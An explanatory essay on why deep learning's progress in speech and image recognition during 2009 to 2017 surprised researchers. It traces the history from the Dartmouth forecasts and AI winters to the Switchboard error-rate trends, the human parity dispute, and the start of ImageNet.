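# Why AI progress surprised researchers in the 2010s, and whether it tells us the pace to come

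## AI before 2010: how progress was measured and why expectations were low

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as following speech, telling a dog from a wolf in a photograph, or playing a board game well. Between about 2009 and 2017, computers became much better at all of these. Some of these fields had seemed stuck for years, and many of their researchers did not expect the change. Most of the gains came from neural networks, an old method that most researchers had dropped. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a journalist's article in Understanding AI, describes an AI course the journalist took at Princeton in autumn 2008, which left the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

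Seeing why so many informed people misjudged the field takes a little vocabulary first, and then some history.

### How researchers keep score

Most claims about progress in AI rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed set of test examples, so anyone can run a system on it and compare the score with last year's. The test examples must be kept out of training, because otherwise a system could score perfectly by storing the answers. Some benchmarks come about almost by accident. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li put together Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, for her own work as a doctoral student. It became a benchmark for computer vision when other researchers began training their programs on the same images and comparing results.

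The usual score for image recognition in the 2010s was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field in *Nature*, print one network's guesses for a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog. The first five are Samoyed, papillon, Pomeranian, Arctic fox and Eskimo dog, so the network is counted as correct. If the animal had been a white wolf, the network's sixth guess, the same list would have counted as an error. Five guesses are allowed because some photographs show several things but carry only one label.

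Speech recognition has the word error rate. It compares a transcript with what the speaker actually said:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words wrongly substituted, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words spoken. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the program writes "the cat sat on a mat now", it has made one substitution and one insertion in six spoken words, an error rate of 2/6, or 33%. Because insertions count, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

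Percentage points can make equal proportional improvements in error rate look unequal. A fall from 30% to 15% is fifteen points and a fall from 6% to 3% is only three, but both halve the number of mistakes.

### How a machine learns from examples

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by connection strengths, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One popular function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights start out random and are then set by training rather than by hand.

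The most common kind of training is supervised learning. People collect examples, such as photographs, and label each with the right answer. The network produces an output for an example, a formula measures how far that output is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, works out whether raising each weight slightly would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Working out these directions is the hard part when a network has many weights in several layers. Backpropagation does it for all the weights in one backward pass through the network, whereas changing each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take a million runs per step for a network with a million weights.

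The smallest network that shows the idea has one input, one unit in the middle and one output. Let the input be 2 and the right answer 1. If the first weight is 0.25, the middle unit produces 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the second weight is 0.6, the output is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Take the error to be half the squared difference between output and answer, which here is ½ × (0.3 − 1)² = 0.245. Backpropagation then runs from the output to the input:

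1. At the output, the error changes at a rate equal to output minus answer: 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The minus sign means that a higher output would give a smaller error.
2. The second weight multiplies the middle unit's 0.5, so the rate for that weight is −0.7 × 0.5 = −0.35.
3. The middle unit affects the output through the second weight, so the rate for the middle unit is −0.7 × 0.6 = −0.42.
4. The first weight multiplies the input of 2, so the rate for that weight is −0.42 × 2 = −0.84.

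These rates are the gradients. Training moves each weight against its gradient, here with a step size of 0.1, so the first weight goes from 0.25 to 0.334 and the second from 0.6 to 0.635. When the network runs again, its output is 0.424 instead of 0.3, and the error has dropped from 0.245 to 0.166. Training repeats these steps many times. By 2015 a typical system might have had hundreds of millions of weights and as many labelled examples, but it used the same chain rule taught in a first calculus course.

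Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels. A program acts, receives a reward or penalty, such as a won or lost game, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022), in *A Brief History of AI*, regard a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s as the first reinforcement learning program. Michie (1973) writes in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that it came to play as well as a good county player, and far better than Samuel.

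In most working systems before the 2010s, engineers first wrote a program that turned raw data, such as pixels or sound, into features, meaning measurements that they believed to be informative. A fairly simple learning method then sorted the features into categories. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against a similar background may nearly match. A simple method that works directly on pixels will group the Samoyed with the wolf, so specialists spent careers designing measurements that ignore pose and lighting but still pick up the small differences between similar animals.

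In deep learning, neural networks with many layers learn features from data instead of relying on specialists to design them. In an image network, the first layer typically comes to respond to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. LeCun and colleagues expected many more successes from the approach because it needs so little engineering by hand. Features designed by hand improve when specialists have good ideas, but learned features can also improve with more data and faster computers.

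### The first hopes and the first disappointment

The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The workshop proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it (Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*).

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read the original texts to see how optimistic AI's founders were. His *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be taking over the hardest problems of science by 1978; by 1970 he had moved his date for a machine cleverer than any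 person to about 1994, give or take a decade. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

But later writers have made the period look sillier than it was. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, although in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. The most extreme quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which has Minsky predicting human-level machine intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article gets at least one basic fact wrong, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

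Sceptics at the time included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, one in which no single component does an easily described job, as in a neural network. But he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in the study of the brain. He also remarked that people tend to extend trends in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their forecasts often turn out too conservative. Muehlhauser thinks that anyone who had spent a full working week on the question in the 1960s would probably have ended up closer to Shannon's view than to Simon's, though he says this is a guess made with hindsight.

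AI research had a series of disappointments in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no prospect of general machine translation, and the government stopped paying for it. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks could not do. A single-layer network, for example, cannot compute "one or the other, but not both". In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI it had commissioned from an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill.

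The *Lighthill Report* (1973) said that discoveries had not produced the promised major impact in any part of the field. It described the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech as "wholly wasted", and reading handwriting looked out of reach. Lighthill thought that if there was one general cause, it was the combinatorial explosion. As a program stores more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows too fast for it to search through them.

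Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh and had strong reasons to resist Lighthill, described the same problem. In one of his examples, the formula of a certain amine allows 14,715,813 different arrangements of its atoms. DENDRAL, a program containing chemists' knowledge of which structures are stable, cut that number to 1,284,792 with the help of data from a mass spectrometer. When it also had the number of methyl groups, from a second instrument, only one structure remained. Both men concluded that programs worked where people had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem. Lighthill counted this as a setback because the intelligence was then largely human, but Michie saw nothing wrong with relying on that knowledge.

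In Britain the report led to a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. In the United States the defence research agency DARPA, which had paid for much of the early work, began asking for timetables and concrete deliverables. Historians usually call this period the first AI winter, but the dates are disputable. Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years in which overall funding held up well.

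### What experts expected after 1973

A rare poll of expert opinion survives from 1972, just before the Lighthill report. Someone, possibly Michie, asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% said twenty years or less, 32% said between twenty and fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

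Only about a quarter of the respondents to Michie's poll shared anything like the founders' optimism. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that the median answer, fifty years to human-level AI, was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of surveys in the following decades. Respondents seem to have had only about five answers to choose from, so someone who expected thirty-five years may have ticked fifty, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about the method. Still, the poll's 63 usable answers are better evidence of what researchers expected than the statements of the few quotable individuals on whom the period's reputation for optimism rests.

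Muehlhauser likewise concluded that after about 1973 few experts discussed high-level machine intelligence (AI that can do most human work at least as well as people) as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the early failures. In one collection of published forecasts, he found just three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth in computer power to when it would match an estimate of the brain's. He acknowledges that the collection is sparse and skewed, since the people who assembled it moved in a narrow circle of futurists. But he drew the same conclusion from several histories of the field, and there seems to be no other survey on the question from before 2005.

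### The boom and bust of expert systems

Funding returned in the 1980s for a more modest product, the expert system, which is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a long list of "if this, then that" rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections, had around 600 rules drawn from interviews with doctors, and it diagnosed about as well as specialists. R1, which configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use and five hundred in development. Over the decade the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions, and Japan's government put more than $1.3 billion into a ten-year plan for intelligent computers.

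The excitement was about useful narrow programs, and even that alarmed older researchers. At a panel in 1984, near the peak of the boom, Drew McDermott warned of a coming "AI winter" if the field did not discipline itself and educate the public. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, trace the collapse that followed partly to the business model, because vendors had to sell expensive specialised workstations along with the software just as cheap personal computers were taking over. A deeper problem was that nobody could write down rules for recognising a face or a spoken word, as specialists could for configuring a computer order, and the attempt to list all the relevant exceptions never ended. Promising companies went bankrupt, and by the early 1990s the term "artificial intelligence" had such a bad name that, according to Toosi and colleagues, researchers preferred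 to call their work "informatics" or "analytics".

A researcher who had lived through both cycles had learned twice over to distrust anyone who expected rapid progress.

### Why most researchers put neural networks aside

Neural networks had their own boom and bust. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation popular (others had found the method earlier), and researchers could train networks with several layers after all. Yann LeCun used the method at Bell Labs to read handwritten postcodes and then bank cheques. His system at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, some twenty years after Lighthill had thought handwriting out of reach. But the approach did badly on larger and more complex images.

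By the late 1990s most of the machine-learning community had given up on neural networks, and researchers in vision and speech ignored them. Part of the objection was theoretical. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error, so it might get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change increases the error although far better weights exist elsewhere. The support vector machine, a rival method from 1992, avoided this problem because its error function is convex, so any minimum that training finds is the lowest there is. It also worked very well on the small datasets of the day. Hinton recalled in an interview, quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, that the rival methods were easier for a novice to apply.

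The practical objection was at least as strong. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that perhaps five laboratories in the world could get the networks to train properly. When LeCun presented a ten-layer network, colleagues replied that it did no better than the previous one, and he answered that there was too little data. Their doubts were reasonable given the evidence at the time. Conferences refused the group's papers, and for years its only dependable support came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

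The few who stayed with neural networks, mainly Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio with their students, thought the obstacle was scale. Hinton later said all three knew neural networks would prove to be the answer once better hardware, more data and slightly better techniques arrived. They also thought their critics cared too much about theoretical guarantees, and LeCun spoke of an epidemic of "convexitis". In 2007, when the field's main conference rejected their proposals, they held their own meeting in a Vancouver hotel. LeCun presented results there in which neural networks beat support vector machines. He argued that if a method works in practice and theory cannot explain why, the theory is at fault.

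The holdouts were right about local minima. LeCun and colleagues reported in 2015 that large networks nearly always end up at solutions of similar quality, whatever their starting point. Around 2006, the Canadian-backed group had found a way to start training deep networks with little labelled data. Each layer first learned to reconstruct the activity of the layer below it, which gave the weights sensible initial values. Backpropagation then tuned the whole network.

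Most of this comes from neural-network researchers looking back after their approach had won, and people in that position rarely remember having had doubts. Cardon and colleagues also complicate the picture of exile with their finding that, from the mid-1990s on, scientific papers cited work on neural networks more than work on symbolic AI, the tradition of rules and logic. But their comparison leaves out support vector machines and covers every discipline, including those where researchers used small networks as statistical tools. Neural networks could have been widely used for modest purposes even though leading machine-learning researchers did not believe they would lead to major advances.

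### Progress that few people called AI

AI made notable advances during this period. In 1992 TD-Gammon, a program that used reinforcement learning, became one of the world's best backgammon players, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Search engines helped people find what they needed on the web, and statistical learning filtered spam and recommended products. Machine translation, the field's most notorious failure in 1966, recovered once researchers stopped trying to write down grammar and instead used large bodies of translated text to estimate which phrases correspond to which. Google launched a free service using this method in 2006. Error rates in many other tasks fell slowly each year as datasets grew, while the computing power used for training grew roughly in step with the speed of chips.

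Little of this raised expectations for AI as a whole. Many early researchers had believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Deep Blue won with a method that Turing and Shannon had outlined around 1950. It looked some moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and chose the move that led to the best score assuming the opponent's strongest replies. With enough speed and a well-tuned scoring formula, this method was sufficient for chess, but it carried over to almost nothing else. Simon's forecast had come true thirty years late, and people learned more about chess from it than about intelligence. The engineers behind the commercial successes mostly did not care whether anyone called their work AI.

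In 2006 veterans of the field gathered at Dartmouth again for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 workshop. The mood, according to Bradbury's British newspaper article *It's a no-brainer*, was that developers still had far to go. Attendees were asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% of respondents said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Many of them were probably students, and some may have taken the question to be about consciousness, so the numbers are a poor guide to expert opinion. But benchmark results gave little reason for more optimism. Scores in conversational speech recognition had flattened, and those in object detection soon would.

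## Speech recognition, 2009 to 2017

The standard test of conversational speech recognition was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which two strangers talk in English about an assigned topic. These calls are much harder to transcribe than dictation because callers hesitate, restart sentences and slur many of their words. In the first full evaluation, in April 1995, the best system had a word error rate of 43% after adapting to each speaker's voice and 50% without, according to a summary by ISIP, a speech research group. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives 19.3% for Cambridge University's system in 2000 and 15.2% for IBM's in 2004. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a plateau of around 15% in the mid-2000s.

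In May 2010 the blogger Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead in an essay titled *Rest in Peas*. He wrote that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001 at 80%, compared with up to 98% for people, and that neither more text nor faster computers had helped since. DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, and the US standards agency NIST had stopped running the tests. Fortner thought the cause was language itself. "Recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" can sound identical, and a program that chooses the more common phrase in such cases tends to lose the rare words that carry the meaning. He argued that more data could not fix this because, by one estimate, there are 10^570 possible sentences. He concluded that computers would have to understand language before they could transcribe it, so speech recognition would have to wait for artificial intelligence instead of leading to it. The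 programmer Jeff Atwood agreed in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, written just after he said "balloon boy" to Google's phone app and it searched for "blue boy".

People in the industry were annoyed. Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that an accuracy figure means little unless someone specifies the task. Callers were already making train reservations and managing bank accounts by voice, and well-tuned systems were more than 90% accurate on narrow tasks. He added that DARPA had not abandoned speech, but after the attacks of September 2001 had funded work on interpreting huge volumes of speech and text in many languages. *Rest in Peas* (kmaclean, 2010), a forum post named after the essay, quotes a similar comment by Jeff Foley of Nuance, which sold the Dragon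 dictation software. Foley said that dictation, with one known speaker and a close microphone, was far more than 80% accurate, and that conversation was a different task on which work continued. Neither man claimed that anyone had solved conversational speech recognition, and Pieraccini hoped that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better approach.

Fortner also had the date of the stall wrong, because error rates were still falling fast in 2004. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English conversational telephone speech recognition system* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports an error rate of 13.5% on another set of calls, a relative reduction of 22.8% from the team's system of a year earlier. *The IBM 2004 Conversational Telephony System for Rich Transcription* (Soltau, Kingsbury and colleagues) reports a gain of about 21% over the best system of 2003. The slowdown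 came around the time that DARPA's programme on conversational speech ended, so part of it may reflect lost money and attention rather than a limit of the method.

### How the old systems worked

The recognisers of the 1990s and 2000s turned sound into words in four steps:

1. A program cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and reduces each frame to a few dozen hand-designed features that describe its mix of frequencies.
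2. A hidden Markov model represents each speech sound as a chain of states, usually three, for its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model either stays in its state or moves to the next, with probabilities learned from data, so the same word can be fast or slow. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only their sounds. A "t" sounds different after "s" than before "r", so systems had separate states for each sound in different surroundings and merged the ones that were nearly alike. A typical Switchboard system ended up with 9,304 of them.
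3. A Gaussian mixture scores how well a frame fits each state. A Gaussian is a bell curve, here in 39 dimensions. A weighted sum of, say, 40 of them with different centres and widths can cover the whole range of frames that a state tends to produce: p(sound | state) = c₁N₁(sound) + … + c₄₀N₄₀(sound), where the weights c add up to 1.
4. A language model estimates from large amounts of text how likely each sequence of words is. In an example of Fortner's, "serve as the inspiration" is ten times likelier than "serve as the installation". The program then searches for the words that give the highest value of p(sound | words) × p(words).

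Foley compared the hidden Markov model to following a baseball game from outside the stadium by listening to the crowd.

Gaussian mixtures were easy to train, and decades of tuning had made them hard to beat. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint paper by groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, uses a sphere to explain the mixtures' weakness. A suitable formula can describe points near the surface of a sphere with a handful of numbers, but a mixture needs a very large number of bell curves to cover the same surface. Speech may be similar. A few moving parts in the throat and mouth produce it, so the sounds people can make occupy a thin, curved region among all the possible combinations of measurements. Mixtures also gained little from including neighbouring frames, because the practical versions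 needed uncorrelated inputs and neighbouring frames are correlated.

### What the deep network replaced

The new systems changed only the third step. A neural network takes in a frame together with its neighbours, typically eleven frames in all, and outputs a probability for every state. This is p(state | sound), whereas the hidden Markov model needs p(sound | state). Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

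p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state)

The program drops the term p(sound) because it is the same for every state and so cannot affect which words the program chooses. This leaves the network's output divided by p(state), the share of training frames that belong to the state.

Suppose silence makes up 30% of all frames and the middle of a certain "t" only 0.1%. For one frame, the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and the "t" a probability of 0.02. Dividing each probability by how common the sound is gives 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 for silence and 0.02 / 0.001 = 20 for the "t". The frame fits the "t" ten times better, and silence got the higher probability only because it is so common.

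The rest of the system stayed the same. To label the training data, researchers ran the old Gaussian recogniser over recordings with known transcripts to work out which state each frame belonged to, then trained the network to predict those states. Researchers had tried the same combination about twenty years earlier, using networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). The gains were too small to displace Gaussian mixtures, and the computers and training methods of the time could not handle many layers and large amounts of speech.

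### From a small test to Switchboard

The first good results from deep networks came in 2009 on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences on which systems identify individual speech sounds. That December, Li Deng and Dong Yu of Microsoft and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto held a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition. An eight-layer network eventually got 20.7% of the sounds in TIMIT wrong, only slightly better than the 21.7% for a strong Gaussian mixture system, and researchers knew that gains on TIMIT often disappeared on larger tasks. But the network did better with less processed measurements of the sound than with those that engineers had refined for Gaussian mixtures, which looked promising.

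Microsoft next tried the method on spoken queries to its Bing search engine, with 24 hours of training recordings full of music, accents and sloppy pronunciation. The share of queries transcribed without a mistake rose from 63.8% to 69.6%. Then Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to Switchboard, training a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each on 309 hours of calls. The error rate fell by about a third on both sets of test calls, from 23.6% to 16.1% on the Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test set and from 27.4% to 18.5% on the other. This turning point in speech recognition came a year before AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012.

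Their intermediate results show where the gain came from. A network with one wide hidden layer and about as many weights had an error rate of 26.0%, higher than that of the Gaussian mixtures. Adding the neighbouring frames lowered it to 22.4%, and rearranging the weights into seven layers lowered it to 17.1%. Cleaner labels and pruning accounted for the rest of the improvement. Pretraining, the layer-by-layer method of 2006 that had revived interest in deep networks, lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. Hinton and colleagues wrote in 2012 that careful choice of the initial random weights could give much of the same benefit with less effort.

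Speed was a worry because a network uses nearly all of its weights on every frame. Engineers cut the time to recognise one second of speech from 1.6 seconds to 0.21 by storing the weights less precisely, and to 0.066 with a graphics processor, a chip originally made for video games. Graphics processors also made training between ten and a hundred times faster.

### How large the break of 2011 was

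The 23.6% baseline was a fair comparison for testing the method, because both systems learned from the same recordings and transcribed the calls in a single pass without adapting to the speaker. But it was much less accurate than the best systems of the previous decade. A Cambridge system had done better in 2000. Hinton and colleagues list a Gaussian system that scored 17.1% on the same test. It trained on 2,000 hours of recordings, adapted to each speaker and made several passes over every call. On the second set of calls it scored 18.6%, against the network's 18.5%. IBM had reached 15.2% in 2004, lower than any of the 2011 results, though possibly on different recordings.

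The new method therefore matched the old records in 2011 without beating them by much. It should have impressed people anyway, because it used less than a sixth of the data and none of the elaborate machinery. Anyone who compared the two methods under equal conditions had reason to expect the record to fall soon, even though it had barely changed that year.

Deep networks improved accuracy more on Switchboard than on other tasks. In the joint paper of 2012, the relative cut in errors was 23% for Google's voice input, where the network had less training data than its rival, but 9% for YouTube videos and 7% for broadcast news. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, described the change as arguably the largest gain from a single technology in the field's history. But he was a co-inventor of the method, and the joint paper gave the title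 of "the biggest single advance" to the 1970s method of training hidden Markov models. Still, deep networks won on all five large tasks, in tests by three different research groups, so the gains are very unlikely to be a fluke.

### Recurrent networks and the end-to-end idea

Within a few years several laboratories could reach error rates of 12% to 14% on Switchboard with fairly simple systems. IBM reached 8.0% in 2015. Saon and colleagues combined a convolutional network with a recurrent one, trained on 1,975 hours of calls, and better language models, some of them also neural networks, then lowered the error rate from 9.3% to 8.0%. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors at many positions in the input. An ordinary network processes each window of frames separately, but a recurrent network carries numbers over from one time step to the next, so earlier sounds can affect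 how it classifies the current one. Later systems relied on a recurrent design called long short-term memory (LSTM), in which learned gates control what the network keeps and drops, and often ran it both forwards and backwards through the recording.

The IBM team took the human error rate to be about 4%. Extrapolating from past trends, they expected machines to match it within a decade, most likely with several orders of magnitude more training data.

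Other researchers wanted to replace the hidden Markov model with an end-to-end system, which learns to turn a recording directly into text. In one version, called connectionist temporal classification, the network outputs a letter or a blank for each frame, and a fixed rule merges repeats and deletes blanks, so "c c – a a t" becomes "cat". Training raises the combined probability of all the frame-by-frame outputs that reduce to the correct transcript, so nobody has to match frames to sounds beforehand. An IBM team improved the accuracy of its conventional system by adding features from such a network, but then got the same improvement by giving the conventional network the input measurements that the other network had used. The record-setting systems of 2015 to 2017 all kept the hidden Markov model, and end-to-end systems displaced it only later.

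### The dispute over human parity

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its system could transcribe conversation as accurately as people. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) could trace the familiar 4% figure for human error only to a "personal communication", so they measured the rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, where one person typed each transcript and a second corrected it. One week the researchers included the test calls in the batch without comment. The transcribers had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, the half of the 2000 test set that consists of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%.

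IBM doubted the human error rates. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three selected transcribers transcribe the same calls, listening to the audio three or four times, and a senior colleague check the results. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and only 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's new system. The team judged that parity was within reach on Switchboard and "a distant dream" on CallHome. They also noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations.

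Stolcke and Droppo (2017), at Microsoft, addressed both objections in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. They noted that IBM had picked its best transcriber by score on the test itself, and that IBM's transcribers could hear whole conversations while Microsoft's heard isolated snippets. With more people and more time, the human error rate would presumably fall further, and it isn't obvious where to stop. They also found that the machine did worse on the four unfamiliar speakers than on the repeated ones, at 7.5% against 5.9%. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, at 7.7% against 6.0%. The four unfamiliar speakers were probably harder to understand, although four speakers are too few for a firm conclusion.

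They also asked visitors at a speech conference to tell human transcripts from machine ones by their mistakes. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not reliably better than guessing. The machine's one distinctive mistake, which people rarely make, was to confuse "uh" with "uh-huh". Speakers say "uh" to keep their turn, while listeners say "uh-huh" to let the speaker continue.

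In August 2017 Microsoft reached a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber, and its researchers accepted that human accuracy varies with effort. The claim of parity holds for calls between strangers, whether the comparison is with professionals doing ordinary work or with one careful transcriber. IBM's objection about CallHome remained unanswered because Microsoft's new paper gave results only for Switchboard.

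Either way, the IBM forecast of 2015 had been too cautious. Machines reached the level of working professionals after one year, with roughly the same 2,000 hours of recordings rather than hundreds of times more. This was partly because the target error rate had risen from 4% to nearly 6%, but by 2017 machines were only about one percentage point away from the old target.

### The pace before and after

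All the results in this table are for the 2000 test set. *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2001) gives Cambridge's overall error rate as 25.4%. If the 19.3% was for Switchboard alone, this implies a rate of about 31% on CallHome.

| Year | System | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cambridge, Gaussian mixtures | 19.3% | about 31% |
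| Before 2011 | Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, several passes | 17.1% | – |
| 2011 | Microsoft's baseline, Gaussian mixtures, 309 hours | 23.6% | – |
| 2011 | Microsoft, deep network, 309 hours | 16.1% | – |
| 2015 | IBM, recurrent and convolutional networks | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| 2016 | Microsoft, combined networks | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Early 2017 | IBM, combined networks | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft, combined networks | 5.1% | – |

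From 2011 to 2017 the error rate on Switchboard fell by about 17% a year, after years of almost no movement. From 1995 to 2004 it had fallen from 43% to 15.2%, or about 11% a year. If that earlier rate had continued, the error rate in 2017 would have been about 3.4%, lower than Microsoft achieved. The comparison is loose, because the test calls changed over the period and because even careful transcribers disagree on more than 4% of words, so no system could have followed the earlier trend indefinitely. But it suggests that deep learning ended a stall and brought the error rate back toward its earlier trend. People who expected the plateau to continue were surprised, and would have made better forecasts by extending a line through the whole record from 1995.

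Years of tuning on one small test set can also exaggerate progress. To check for this, the 2017 IBM team ran its networks on test sets that researchers had left alone for more than a decade. One LSTM model had an error rate of 10.7% on the 2002 set, where Woodland, Evermann and colleagues (2002) had reported 23.9%, apparently on the same calls. The progress was real, but the model's 7.2% error rate on Switchboard overstated its accuracy on other test sets.

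### What the benchmark left out

The Switchboard recordings are English telephone calls, mostly with one speaker per line, and most of the training recordings are similar. The systems did much worse outside those conditions. In the 2012 joint paper, the deep network still got 47.6% of the words in YouTube videos wrong. Even within CallHome, Microsoft's 2016 system, which assumed one voice per line, had error rates of 37.5% and 64.7% on two people who shared a line with the main speaker.

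An average over 40 speakers also cannot show whether a system works equally well for different groups. Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested five companies' systems in 2020 and found an average error rate of 35% for Black American speakers, against 19% for white speakers. By 2026, automatic transcription had become a routine feature of phones, video meetings and AI assistants, in dozens of languages. Noise, overlapping voices and accents that are rare in the training data still make it less accurate.

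## Image recognition, 2009 to 2017

Computer vision in 2009 relied on hand-designed features, the most popular of which were SIFT and HOG. Both describe a patch of a photograph by its edges. A program divides the patch into small blocks, finds the direction in which brightness changes at each pixel, and tallies these directions within each block. The tallies change little when the light changes or the object moves slightly. A support vector machine, or a similar simple method, then learns which tallies go with a bicycle and which with a cow.

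The main test for such systems was PASCAL VOC, an annual contest that began in 2005. In its detection task, a program had to find every object from 20 categories and draw a box around each. The program ranked its boxes in each category by confidence. Its average precision for a category was high if it found most of the objects and ranked correct boxes above wrong ones. The overall score, mean average precision (mAP), was the mean over all 20 categories.

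Scores on this task rose slowly from 2010 to 2012. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) attributes the small gains to combining existing systems or slightly changing methods that already worked. On the 2010 test set, the widely used deformable part model, which relies on HOG, had a mAP of 33.4%, and the previous leading system had 40.4%. The paper's system, R-CNN, reached 53.7%. It replaced SIFT and HOG with features that a neural network had learned, mostly from ImageNet, a different and much larger collection of photographs.

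### A dataset that seemed too large

Fei-Fei Li, who had made Caltech 101, started work on ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. She had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training sets. She had also become obsessed with an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object, and she wanted a dataset that covered all the common ones. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words. Removing the verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth" left her with about 22,000 categories.

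A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". According to Understanding AI, people doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images, and it was unclear whether anyone could label them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do it. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years, but the project strained Li's research budget throughout.

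*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the ImageNet team collected and labelled its pictures. The team entered each category's synonyms into several image search engines, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers then saw the results next to a definition and marked the pictures that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and more of them had to agree on a hard category such as "Burmese cat" than on "cat". Other people checked a sample of 80 mammal and vehicle categories and found 99.7% of the labels correct. The full collection grew to 14 million images.

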